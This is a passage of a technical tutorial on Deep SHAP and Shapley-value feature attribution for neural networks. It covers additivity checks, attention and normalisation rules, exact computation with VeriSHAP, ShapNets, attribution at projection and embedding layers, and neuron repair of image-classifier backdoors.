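A more accurate rule at one layer can make the final attributions less accurate. For the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1 and neither feature can raise it alone, so the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). The inner ReLU is the running example, and its exact values are (1.5, 0.5). The outer ReLU turns a change of 2 in its input into a change of 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. Multiplying the inner ReLU's exact values by 1/2 gives (0.75, 0.25). Using Rescale at both layers gives (2/3, 1/3), which is closer to the exact values for the full network.

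### What an additivity check can detect

All the rules divide up the same total. The table compares them on four small networks, each with the baseline (0, 0).

| Network | Input | Change in output | Rescale | RevealCancel | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | (4/3, 2/3) | (4/3, 2/3) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1) | (3, 2) | 1 | (3, −2) | (2.5, −1.5) | (2.5, −1.5) |
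| x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) | (2, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Every set of attributions adds up to the change in the output, so an additivity check would accept the wrong answers along with the right ones. This follows from the induction proof in the previous section, which assumes only that each step's rule is additive, however it divides the total. A rule that gave the whole change in each unit to the first input that had changed would also pass the check.

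The check is still worth running because it tests the software. If it fails, either rounding errors have built up or the backward pass did not apply an additive rule everywhere, usually because some operation kept its ordinary gradient. Passing is weaker evidence, even about the software, because if the check uses attributions averaged over a background set, an excess against one baseline can offset a shortfall against another.

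Testing Deep SHAP's accuracy requires a second estimate that does not rely on the backward pass. One option is to draw feature orders at random, using the same background set, and average what each feature adds to the output. Sarpong and Commey note that this estimate is unbiased and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. It is too slow for a whole dataset, which is why people use Deep SHAP, but it is practical for a few dozen predictions. Differences well beyond the sampling error are then due to Deep SHAP's bias for that network and background set.

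### Products, attention and layer normalisation

Steps that multiply or divide activations need further rules. Suppose a unit computes a × b, and its factors change from a₀ and b₀ on the baseline to a₁ and b₁ on the input. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values of the product:

credit to a = (a₁ − a₀) × (b₀ + b₁)/2

credit to b = (b₁ − b₀) × (a₀ + a₁)/2

For a product of two inputs, each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's values at the input and at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the product x1 × x2 at (1, 1) to show how the baseline affects the credit each factor receives. The credit is (1/2, 1/2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). Multiplying each factor's change from the baseline by its multiplier gives both results.

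Ordinary backpropagation uses b₁ as the multiplier for a and a₁ as the multiplier for b. The two contributions add up to the true change plus (a₁ − a₀) × (b₁ − b₀). In the earlier example, ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2), both factors rise by 1, so the excess is 1. The excess is zero when only one factor changes and small when both change slightly, so a check that tolerates small discrepancies can fail to detect a missing product rule.

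An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, computes two sets of products. For each position in a sequence, such as a word in a sentence, it uses learned linear maps to compute three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, applies a softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, then multiplies the values by these weights and adds the results to get a weighted average.

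The product formulas are exact for the first set of attention scores in a network if the queries and keys are linear functions of the features. Their product then contains interactions between at most two features, and the formulas split each interaction equally between them. The formulas are not guaranteed to be exact for the later product of attention weights and values, because the weights have already passed through a softmax.

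The softmax needs more than the Rescale rule, since every weight depends on all the scores. It can be split into an exponential for each score, a sum, and a division. Rescale applies to the exponentials and the linear rule to the sum, but the division has two changing inputs and needs its own rule.

Layer normalisation has the same difficulty. It subtracts the mean of a layer's activations from each activation, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose that, between the baseline and the input, one activation's distance from the mean rises from 1 to 4 while the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. The quotient then rises from 1 to 2. Averaging over the two orders in which these changes can be made gives the distance a credit of 2.25 and the standard deviation −1.25, which sum to the actual change of 1. Multiplying the ordinary gradient at the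 input by each change gives 1.5 and −1, which sum to only 0.5. Holding the standard deviation constant at 2 would give 1.5 to the distance and nothing to the standard deviation, which also doesn't sum to 1. Batch normalisation avoids the problem when a trained network makes predictions, because it then uses a stored mean and standard deviation, and dividing by a constant is linear.

Deep SHAP software therefore needs a rule for each such operation. The supported operations differ between packages and can change between versions, so an additivity check on the actual model is more informative than the name of its architecture. Even with a correct rule for every product and division, Deep SHAP only approximates Shapley values for a transformer, because the model applies many nonlinear steps in sequence.

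Methods that use only a network's outputs avoid the issue. KernelSHAP, for example, runs the model on a sample of coalitions and estimates the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs. It works on any architecture but needs many more runs of the network than Deep SHAP.

### The difficulty of exact computation

Computer scientists believe that no fast backward pass can compute exact Shapley values for every neural network. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many true/false assignments satisfy a logical formula. Counting these assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, which is already NP-hard.

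The result concerns the worst case, so the values for a particular network may still be easy to compute. Boetius and colleagues exploit this with an algorithm called VeriSHAP, which calculates a lower and an upper bound on each feature's Shapley value and tightens them until they meet or are close enough for the user.

VeriSHAP sorts the coalitions into groups. A group might contain every coalition that includes feature 3 and excludes feature 7. The algorithm then uses bound propagation, a technique for proving that a network behaves safely over a range of inputs. This passes ranges through the layers in place of single numbers, and yields limits that a feature's marginal contribution cannot exceed for any coalition in the group. If a group fixes s features, r of them as present, its total weight in the Shapley formula is

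1 / ( (s + 1) × C(s, r) )

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s. The algorithm can therefore weight a group without listing its coalitions. If the limits for a group are far apart, it picks another feature and splits the group into coalitions with and without it.

In the running example, x1 adds 1 to the empty coalition and 2 to the coalition containing x2. The tightest bounds that cover both coalitions are 1 and 2, so the Shapley value of x1 must lie between them. Splitting on x2 puts each coalition in its own group with a weight of 1/2, and both bounds become 1.5.

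The algorithm saves computation on groups where the network is linear. The marginal contribution is constant there, so the limits are equal and these groups need no further splitting. For a linear model, the algorithm finishes at the first step.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, the SHAP package's optimised enumeration of all coalitions. They trained small networks on public datasets and explained the first ten test samples for each, using 100 baselines and a 600-second time limit. The table shows median times for some of the datasets. "Within 10%" means half the distance between the bounds was at most 10% of the network's output.

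| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Automobile | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | 269 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

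Exact computation on these datasets thus extended from 2²⁰ coalitions to 2²⁵, and useful bounds to 2⁶⁰. However, a margin of 10% in either direction may be too wide to rank 60 features. If their attributions all had the same sign and shared the output equally, each would be less than 2% of it. In a separate run on one Sonar sample, the margin fell to 1.13% after 400 seconds of computation.

The number of features is a poor guide to how hard Shapley values are to compute. VeriSHAP could not find tight bounds for a hepatitis dataset with 28 features, although it did for others with more. In another experiment, the features were the squares of an 8 by 8 grid over an image of a handwritten digit, with a zero baseline. The 64 squares form 2⁶⁴ coalitions, but VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant over many of them. The activation function also matters.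 For networks trained on the Mushroom data, exact values took 25 seconds with ReLUs and 670 seconds with tanh, which has no linear segments.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the one for the Automobile data has just two hidden layers of 32 units each. VeriSHAP is therefore more useful for testing faster methods than for replacing them. Boetius and colleagues point out that researchers have usually tested such methods on toy networks or other kinds of model, and that the results may not carry over to realistic networks. In their main experiments, they used the exact values to compare three sampling methods, including KernelSHAP. The same approach could measure Deep SHAP's error on ordinary trained networks.

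### Networks that compute their own Shapley values

Another way to avoid a long computation is to design a network whose Shapley values are easy to compute. The simplest case is a generalised additive model, which applies a separate function to each feature and adds up the results. The features do not interact, so each feature's Shapley value is its function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline.

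The ShapNets of Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), introduced in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, allow limited interactions. They consist of modules that each contain a small neural network with a few inputs, usually two to four. A module runs its inner network on every coalition of its inputs, which takes four runs for two inputs, and outputs the exact Shapley values instead of the inner network's usual output.

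A Shallow ShapNet runs many modules in parallel and adds up their outputs. Because Shapley values are linear, these sums are the exact Shapley values for the whole model. The prediction is the total of the attributions, so one forward pass produces both. However, a model built from two-input modules can represent interactions between pairs of features but not among three.

A Deep ShapNet removes this restriction by feeding the Shapley values from one layer into the modules of the next, pairing the features differently each time. Its attributions still sum correctly, and a feature at its baseline value still receives zero, but they are no longer guaranteed to be exact. In the example with two ReLUs in sequence, exact values at each layer do not combine into exact values for the whole.

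Wang and colleagues also measured Deep SHAP's error directly, which is rare. They trained ShapNets on a synthetic regression problem with 16 features, the Yeast dataset with 8 and a breast cancer dataset with 30. They compared several explanations of each model with its exact Shapley values, or with close approximations where the exact values required too much computation. The table gives the average differences.

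| Data | Model | Deep SHAP | KernelSHAP, default settings | The model's own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Deep ShapNet | 3.71 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| Synthetic | Shallow ShapNet | 3.88 | 0.0002 | below 0.000001 |
| Yeast | Deep ShapNet | 0.307 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Yeast | Shallow ShapNet | 0.516 | 0 | below 0.000001 |
| Breast cancer | Deep ShapNet | 0.120 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Breast cancer | Shallow ShapNet | 0.058 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

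Deep SHAP did far worse than KernelSHAP on every trained model. KernelSHAP's perfect score on Yeast is expected because eight features have only 256 coalitions. Deep SHAP's errors on the synthetic data are too large to be a fair measure of the Rescale rule. The synthetic target is essentially the sum of the squares of 16 numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, which averages about 1.3 and cannot exceed 4. The trained models predicted it closely, so an average error of 3.7 is nearly three times their typical output. A more likely cause of these errors is that the Deep SHAP software could not handle the unusual modules, each of which runs its inner network several times and combines the results. An additivity check would help to test this.

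On untrained Deep ShapNets, by contrast, Deep SHAP differed from the exact values by only 0.00003, while KernelSHAP with default settings was off by 213,000, which looks like a numerical failure. The experiment shows that Deep SHAP can be badly wrong on an unfamiliar architecture, but it gives little indication of the error to expect on a standard ReLU network.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee evaluated their version mainly with ablation tests, which measure how the output responds when features are replaced in order of attribution. On handwritten digits, it performed about as well as a sampling method that estimates Shapley values without bias, and was much faster. This suggests it picked out similar pixels as important, but the test does not measure how far each attribution is from its exact value. For high-stakes decisions, Chen and colleagues suggest either using a method with stronger guarantees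 and running it to completion, or using an interpretable model instead.

Building Shapley values into the network lowers accuracy only slightly on small problems. On the breast cancer data, the Deep ShapNet classified 95.9% of cases correctly, against 96.6% for an ordinary network needing similar computation. On CIFAR-10 it reached 82.1%, above the 80.0% of a comparable convolutional network but far below the best published result at the time, 99.7%. A ShapNet needs roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

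The synthetic problem is a weak test of whether the design can represent complicated interactions. Its target includes the product of all 16 features, but because no feature exceeds 0.5 in size, the product is never larger than 0.00002. The noise that Wang and colleagues added has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a model could leave out the product with no visible loss of accuracy. The generalised additive model, which has no interactions, did about as well as the Deep ShapNet.

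Boetius and colleagues list several newer designs, including HarsanyiNet (2023), that also obtain exact Shapley values by restricting the architecture. The model has to be built this way from the start, so someone who has to explain an existing network would need to train a replacement, and the attributions would describe the replacement.

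## Attribution at a projection layer

Deep SHAP computes a multiplier for every hidden unit as it works backward from the output to the inputs. A user can stop at a hidden layer to find how much each of its units contributed to the output, or continue to the inputs to find how much each feature contributed. At a projection layer, h = Wx + b, the second calculation takes just one more matrix multiplication.

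Let Δx be the difference between the input and one baseline. The constants in the projection cancel, so the units change by Δh = WΔx. If mⱼ is the multiplier of unit j, then the attribution of that unit is

φ(hⱼ) = mⱼ Δhⱼ

Passing the credit through the projection gives feature i

φᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼ Wⱼᵢ Δxᵢ

In this example, a projection maps three features to two units, h1 = x1 + x2 − x3 and h2 = 2x3 − x2. The rest of the network computes f = 2h1 − h2, so the multipliers are m₁ = 2 and m₂ = −1. The baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the input is (1, 1, 1), so Δh = (1, 1). Each entry in the table is mⱼ Wⱼᵢ Δxᵢ, the credit that feature i receives through unit j.

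| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Unit's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Feature's attribution | 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 |

Each row sums to a unit's attribution, and each column sums to a feature's attribution. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, the change in the output. This holds whenever every path from the features to the output runs through h. If a skip connection carries x past the layer, the units account for only part of the change.

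The unit attributions show which entries of the hidden vector moved the output, and the feature attributions show each feature's total effect through all the units. Here x3 has the largest effect, −4, but the unit attributions don't show this because x1 and x2 raise h1 by more than x3 lowers it.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee interpret the attributions at a hidden layer as an explanation of the rest of the model, with the hidden vector for x as the input and the hidden vector for the original baseline as the baseline. They use a simulated bank to show how this differs from attribution to the original features. One model computes a fraud score, another computes a credit score, and a third predicts the applicant's risk from these scores and some further features. Explaining the third model alone shows that both scores matter a great deal, but the applicant still does not know which part of their record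 produced them. When they propagated the attributions to the original features, they found that the fraud score relied heavily on the number of months since the applicant's oldest trade, and the credit score on the number of months since the latest delinquency.

Stopping at the projection can also make the attributions more accurate. In the running example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the projection has only one unit, so that unit receives the whole change in the output, which is its exact Shapley value. The error described in the previous section appears only when Deep SHAP passes the credit back through the projection to x1 and x2.

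### The same vector in other coordinates

Unit attributions depend on the coordinates in which a network happens to store its hidden vector. In the example above, Δh is (1, 1), the multipliers are (2, −1) and the units' attributions are (2, −1). Suppose another network stores the sum and the difference of the two units instead:

u1 = h1 + h2, u2 = h1 − h2

The same output is now f = (1/2)u1 + (3/2)u2. Between the baseline and the input, u1 rises by 2 and u2 stays the same, so the attributions are (1, 0). The negative contribution has disappeared, although both networks compute the same output from the same information.

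Exact Shapley values at the layer also depend on the choice of coordinates. The later part of the network is linear in this example, so the attributions (2, −1) for h and (1, 0) for u are already exact. Shapley's rule treats each coordinate as a player, so changing the coordinates changes the players. Adding h1 alone moves the hidden vector from (0, 0) to (1, 0), while adding u1 alone moves it to (1, 1), because u2 does not change. Implementation invariance does not remove this dependence, because it applies only to networks that compute the same function of the same inputs, and f is a different function of u than of h.

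The attributions of the input features do not change. To prove this, let u = Ah for any invertible matrix A. The projection to u has the weights AW, and the later layers must first multiply u by A⁻¹ to recover h. This is a linear step, so if m is the row of multipliers for h, the chain rule gives the multipliers for u:

m′ = mA⁻¹

Passing the credit on to feature i then gives

(m′AW)ᵢ Δxᵢ = (mA⁻¹AW)ᵢ Δxᵢ = (mW)ᵢ Δxᵢ

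The matrix and its inverse cancel, leaving the original formula. Nothing after h changes, so m stays the same. The argument applies to each baseline in a background set, and therefore to the average.

The proof assumes that a linear step always uses its weights as multipliers, even for a unit that has not changed. The recursion of Chen, Lundberg and Lee breaks this assumption by setting any division by zero to 0. In the new coordinates, u2 has not changed, so their convention would replace its multiplier of 3/2 with 0. The feature attributions would then be (0.5, 0, 0.5) instead of (2, 3, −4), though both sum to 1.

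Some changes of coordinates preserve the attribution of each unit. Multiplying a unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves its attribution the same, because its multiplier shrinks by the same factor as its difference from the reference grows. Reordering the units only reorders the attributions. Mixing units is what causes problems, and how freely a designer could mix them depends on the next layer. If a ReLU acts on each unit separately, applying it to u1 and u2 instead would generally produce a different function, so the individual units have a definite role in the computation. There is much less reason to assign such a role to the individual entries of a vector that goes straight into another linear map.

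### Projections in practice

In a network for tabular data, the first layer often projects all the columns into a hidden space. Attributions to the columns are usually more useful than attributions to the hidden units, because the columns have names, such as age or income, while the hidden units are unnamed mixtures of them.

Choosing a layer is harder with a frozen encoder. Developers often take a large pretrained network, keep its weights fixed, and train a projection and a small classifier on its output. To explain the classifier in terms of the projected vector, they can store the encoder's outputs for the input and the background set, then run Deep SHAP on only the projection and classifier. This avoids a backward pass through the encoder and any errors its attention and normalisation layers would introduce. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)*, a tutorial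 for a related gradient-based method, gives a similar reason for choosing a higher layer of an image network: it is closer to the output, and the prediction is easier to explain from there.

The explanation is easier partly because it covers less of the computation. In one experiment, Chen, Lundberg and Lee used a convolutional network to extract features from handwritten digits and a tree model to recognise zeros from those features. The features mean nothing to a human reader, so the researchers propagated the attributions back to the pixels. Both the ring of the zero and the empty space in its centre were important.

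### From embedding dimensions to one token score

A language model receives a list of token ids, which are integers that number the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. The network uses each id only to look up a row in a table of embedding vectors. No token lies between ids 500 and 501, so the lookup has no gradient with respect to the id, and software that reuses gradient code cannot propagate attributions through it. It has to compute attributions for the embedding vectors instead, which gives one number for each dimension of each token.

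The lookup is nevertheless equivalent to a projection. A one-hot vector has a 1 at the token's id and zeros everywhere else, and multiplying it by the embedding table E selects the token's row. Suppose the input has token t at a position where the baseline has token s. The one-hot vector then changes by +1 at t and −1 at s. Applying the formula for input features to these two entries and adding the results gives

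Σₖ mₖ (Eₜₖ − Eₛₖ)

where k runs over the embedding dimensions. This is the sum of the signed attributions of those dimensions. Adding them up is therefore the same as passing the credit back to the position in the text. If the network adds a position vector to each embedding, that vector is the same for the input and the baseline and cancels.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee use the same sum for any grouping that puts each feature in exactly one group. The sum preserves additivity. For tokens, it does not depend on the coordinates, as long as a change of coordinates mixes dimensions only within each token. The result is the same whether the dimensions are added before or after averaging over the background set.

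The exact Shapley values of a token's dimensions can add up to a different total from the token's Shapley value as a single player. Suppose the output rises by 1 only when both dimensions of token A and the single dimension of token B have changed. If the three dimensions are the players, each receives 1/3, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3, but if the two tokens are the players, each receives 1/2. Anyone who checks Deep SHAP's token scores against sampled Shapley values first has to decide whether to treat dimensions or tokens as the players.

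Many users instead add the absolute values or take the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. These scores can reverse the ranking of two tokens.

| Token | Attributions of its dimensions | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3) | 0 | 6 | 4.24 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

If the later layers are linear, replacing A with its baseline token leaves the output unchanged, so zero is the correct score for how much A moved the output. The norm is large because A differs from its baseline token along dimensions that affect the output, but these effects cancel. The norm does not show whether a token raises or lowers the output, and norms do not add up to the change in the output.

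Both alternatives also depend on the choice of coordinates. For the attributions (2, −1) above, the absolute values sum to 3 and the norm is 2.24. After the change to sums and differences, the attributions are (1, 0) and both scores are 1. The signed sum is 1 before and after the change.

The best-known argument for the norm comes from experiments in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022). Zaman and Belinkov tested eight attribution methods, though not Deep SHAP, on two multilingual models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that a faithful method should highlight matching words in a sentence and its translation. They explained predictions for English sentences and their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations, matched the words automatically, and computed the rank correlation between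 the scores. The table shows some of the results for explanations of the top predicted class. Taking the mean over dimensions ranks words the same way as the signed sum.

| Method | Mean over dimensions | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The norm looks far better, but the last row casts doubt on the test. Layer activation is only the size of the numbers in a layer. It does not use the predicted class, so it cannot explain why the model chose that class, yet it scores almost as well as the best method. A high correlation may mean only that some words have large vectors in every language. Sampled Shapley values, which give one signed score per word without aggregation, reached only 0.23. The experiment shows that norms are more stable across translations, which may be useful for highlighting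 words, but it gives little reason to prefer them for measuring how much each word changed the output.

### What the layer cannot show

Unit attributions depend only on the hidden vectors for the input and the baseline and on the layers that follow. Suppose two image encoders produce the same hidden vectors for a photograph and its baseline, one by detecting the animal and the other by detecting the grass behind it. If the same classifier follows both encoders, the unit attributions are identical. A user has to propagate the attributions back to the pixels, or test how the encoder responds to changes in the image, to find out whether the classifier relies on the background.

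The Shapley values at a hidden layer also depend on vectors that the network may never produce. A coalition takes some units from the input's hidden vector and the rest from the baseline's. If a projection turns 3 features into 100 units, its outputs fill at most a three-dimensional slice of the 100-dimensional space, and most mixed vectors lie outside it. This objection is stronger than the one about improbable combinations of input features, because no input could produce the vectors outside the slice.

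The effect can be seen with one feature and two units, h1 = x and h2 = −x, followed by

f = ReLU(h1 + h2 + 1)

The two units always cancel, so the output is 1 for every x. For the input 1 and the baseline 0, the hidden vector changes from (0, 0) to (1, −1). No input produces the mixed vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1), which would give outputs of 2 and 0. The exact Shapley values of the units are 1 and −1, and Deep SHAP gives the same values if it uses the gradient for the unchanged ReLU. Passing these values back gives x an attribution of 1 − 1 = 0.

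The unit attributions are correct for the later part of the network, which would respond if someone could change one unit alone. Researchers who edit activations directly can make such changes, so the mixed vectors correspond to experiments they can run. For a question about how the network responds to its inputs, the relevant attribution is the zero for x.

### Selecting a layer in software

In PyTorch, SHAP's DeepExplainer accepts a pair, (model, layer), and returns attributions for the layer's input. Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, documents a similar tool, LayerDeepLiftShap, in *Layer Attribution*. LayerDeepLiftShap returns attributions for the layer's output by default, so naming the same layer in both packages gives attributions for different values.

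| Values to credit | SHAP's DeepExplainer | Captum's LayerDeepLiftShap |
|---|---|---|
| x, entering the projection | name the projection | name the projection and set `attribute_to_layer_input=True` |
| h, leaving the projection | name the layer that receives h | name the projection |
| Token embeddings | name the layer that receives them | name the embedding layer |

When W is not square, x and h have different lengths, so the shape of the result shows whether the attributions are for x or h. In the SHAP package, the named layer has to be a PyTorch module. If the code applies the ReLU as a plain function, the next module receives ReLU(h) instead of h. To get attributions for h, the user can insert a module before the ReLU that returns its input unchanged, and name that module.

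In both packages, the user supplies the background set at the model's original input, and the software computes the hidden baselines. For a text model, the background set consists of lists of token ids, each as long as the input. With TensorFlow, DeepExplainer instead accepts a pair of tensors that mark the start and end of the model to explain, and the background data must match the starting tensor. A user who starts at a hidden tensor therefore has to supply hidden activations.

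Captum can also return the error in the additivity total for each pair of input and baseline, so errors against different baselines cannot cancel out. With `multiply_by_inputs=False`, Captum returns the multipliers without multiplying them by Δh. A user can then apply W by hand to produce a table like the one at the start of this section, but should do so one baseline at a time, because the multipliers vary between baselines and the average of mⱼΔxᵢ is generally not the average of mⱼ times the average of Δxᵢ.

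If an encoder has many layers, a single matrix is not enough to split one unit's attribution among the inputs. Captum can compute this split for conductance, a different attribution method that uses gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

### A layer with named units

The meaning of hidden units is less of a problem if the designer fixes it in advance. Kim and Lee (2022), in *PINNet*, built a network that predicts Alzheimer's disease from the activity of 8,922 genes. Its first hidden layer has a unit for each biological pathway, a set of genes that work together on some function. A mask sets the weights of all other genes to zero:

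p = tanh( ((W ∘ M)g) ∘ u )

Here g contains the gene measurements, and ∘ means elementwise multiplication. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if gene j belongs to pathway i and 0 otherwise. The vector u divides each pathway's sum by the square root of its number of genes. Besides the pathway units, the layer has 32, 64 or 128 ordinary units that take every gene as input.

The researchers trained versions with 4,026 processes from the Gene Ontology database and with 168 pathways from the KEGG database. They used brain tissue from 310 patients and 157 controls, and blood from 113 patients and 244 controls. They used DeepExplainer to compute attributions for the genes and, separately, for the pathway units, then combined the absolute values across ten cross-validation models into importance scores.

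The pathway layer had little effect on accuracy. On brain tissue, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect discrimination) was 0.974 and 0.976 for the two versions and 0.974 for an ordinary network. On blood, it was 0.636 and 0.642 for the two versions and 0.614 for the ordinary network, but the results varied by about 0.1 between test folds.

The gene attributions gave the clearer result. Genes that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's disease scored significantly higher than other genes in every version of PINNet. In the ordinary network, this held only partly for brain tissue and not at all for blood. The mask seems to steer training towards known disease genes, but high-scoring genes may not be needed for prediction. A new network trained on the top 10% of genes from the brain models reached 0.972 or 0.974, while one trained on a random 10% reached 0.975.

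The evidence for the pathway scores is weaker. Averaged over the ten models, the highest importance score was 11.9 standard deviations for a gene but only 1.5 for a pathway, so few pathways stood out consistently. No pathway differed significantly between blood and brain. Kim and Lee note that several high-ranking pathways have known links to the disease, such as immune responses in blood and KEGG's own Alzheimer's pathway in brain tissue. But any ranking would probably include some plausible matches, because there are thousands of candidates and a large literature.

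A unit named after a pathway also may not capture everything the pathway does. Pathways in the Gene Ontology version average 84 genes, which implies that each gene feeds about 38 pathway units on average. Training can spread the same signal over these units in different ways, which may explain why the ten models did not agree on a few dominant pathways. The KEGG version has at most 0.8 pathway memberships per gene on average, so at least a fifth of the genes belong to no pathway and can act only through the ordinary units. The pathway attributions leave out the credit that goes to the ordinary units.

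Design choices also affect the scores. The correlation between a pathway's importance and its number of genes had an absolute value of 0.43 in the Gene Ontology model of blood without division by the square root of pathway size, but all the correlations were below 0.1 with it. The network also applies layer normalisation directly after the pathway layer, so both sets of attributions depend on how the software handled that step.

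Pathway scores do not require a pathway layer. Chen, Lundberg and Lee also predicted Alzheimer's disease from gene activity, but they used an ordinary network and summed the gene attributions within each KEGG pathway. This sum measures what the pathway's genes contributed by every route through the network, whereas PINNet's unit attribution measures what passed through one unit.

Because pathways overlap, a gene can count more than once. The paper corrects for this by putting genes without a pathway into a residual group and scaling all the group scores to restore the correct total, though the printed formula has the scaling ratio inverted. The correction can distort the scores when attributions have different signs. Suppose two genes have attributions of 3 and −2, one pathway contains both, and another contains only the second gene. The pathway sums are 1 and −2, which add up to −1, while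 the correct total is 1. The scaling factor is therefore −1, and both pathway scores change sign. Reporting the unscaled sums and stating that the pathways overlap would avoid this.

### Individual neurons

Engineers can also use unit attributions to decide which part of a network to change. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Deep SHAP to find neurons responsible for unwanted behaviour and then adjusts their weights. Its main example is a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger, such as a small block of pixels, makes an image classifier choose the attacker's class.

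To create the fault, they trained a normal classifier for ten more epochs on data that included images with the trigger. They then gave the original and the attacked network the same triggered image and computed attributions for the units in each layer, using harmless images as the background. The score of a neuron is the absolute difference between its attributions in the two networks:

C(j) = | S_attacked(j) − S_clean(j) |

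A layer's score is the average of these differences over its units. The procedure selects the highest-scoring layers, then the highest-scoring neurons within them. An optimiser called CMA-ES then tries random changes to the selected neurons' weights and gradually concentrates on those that remove the fault without hurting accuracy.

The layer score needs absolute values because attributions are additive. In a network without skip connections, the signed attributions in each layer sum to the same total, so the difference between the two networks' totals would be the same for every layer. Absolute differences vary between layers, but they also depend on how the network arranges information among its units. Comparing the same unit in both networks is reasonable here because one network is a slightly retrained copy of the other. Two networks trained independently could store the same information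 in different units.

Sun and colleagues tested the ranking by repairing top-ranked, randomly chosen and bottom-ranked neurons. The table shows the change in the success rates of the backdoor and of adversarial images (images with tiny changes designed to fool the classifier), and in a measure of racial unfairness in income predictions.

| Fault | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
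| Backdoor | −99.1% | −0.5% | −0.1% |
| Adversarial images | −95.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| Racial unfairness | −90.8% | −36.4% | −16.7% |

Repairing the top-ranked neurons reduced accuracy by no more than 2.4%. These results are stronger evidence than a plausible-looking ranking because they come from changing the neurons and measuring the effect. The optimiser can remove the fault by adjusting the selected neurons, but the fault may not lie only in them, since changing a downstream neuron can block a signal that arose elsewhere. For unfairness, repairing random neurons achieved more than a third of the reduction, so the optimiser accounts for part of the success.

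The comparison also does not show how much Deep SHAP itself contributes. If the random neurons came from the whole network, some of the gap may be due to the choice of layer. In the paper's detailed example, the two highest-scoring layers were the last two fully connected ones, close to the output. Selecting neurons by the simple difference in their activations, then repairing them with the same optimiser, would be a more demanding comparison than random selection. The backdoor procedure also has a practical limit, because it requires a clean copy of the network, which the owner could use in place of the attacked one.

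## Explaining a logit or a probability

A network that predicts illness, fraud or default usually computes a logit z and then turns it into a probability p with a sigmoid. Deep SHAP can start its backward pass from either number. The choice determines whether the attributions, for input features or for a projection layer's units, are measured in logits or in probabilities. With more than one baseline, it can also change which feature ranks first.

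### The logit link and the `link` option

In statistics, a link function maps the average of an outcome to the scale on which a model adds up its terms. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average is a probability p, and the usual link is the logit, which maps p to its log-odds z. The sigmoid maps z back to p.

The SHAP package uses an argument named `link` in two places, with different effects. In KernelExplainer, the package's version of KernelSHAP, `link="logit"` changes the calculation, so that a model that outputs probabilities gets attributions in log-odds. In a force plot, a chart that lays a prediction's attributions end to end, `link="logit"` only changes the axis labels to probabilities, and the bar lengths stay in log-odds. SHAP's documentation lists no `link` argument for DeepExplainer. It explains whatever the supplied model outputs, so the user chooses between logits and probabilities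 by passing the network without or with its final sigmoid.

The relabelled axis is easy to misread because the change in probability across a feature's bar is not that feature's attribution in probability. The change depends on the order in which the plot draws the features. Suppose x1 contributes 4 to the logit and x2 contributes 1, starting from a logit of 0. If the plot draws x1 first, the bar for x2 runs from 0.982 to 0.993. If it draws x2 first, the same bar runs from 0.5 to 0.731.

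Applying the sigmoid to each attribution does not work either. Attributions of 4 and 1 become 0.982 and 0.731, which sum to 1.713, although the probability rises by only 0.493. A feature with no effect would receive σ(0) = 0.5. The sigmoid converts a logit to a probability, but an attribution is a change in the logit, and the same change affects the probability differently depending on the starting logit. Adding 1 to the logit raises the probability by 0.231 from z = 0 but by only 0.011 from z = 4.

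Explanations of the logit and of the probability start from different values. If two baselines have logits of 0 and 4, their mean logit is 2, and σ(2) is 0.881. Their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982, with a mean of 0.741. KernelExplainer's logit link starts from a third value, 1.05 instead of 2, because it averages the probabilities before taking the log-odds.

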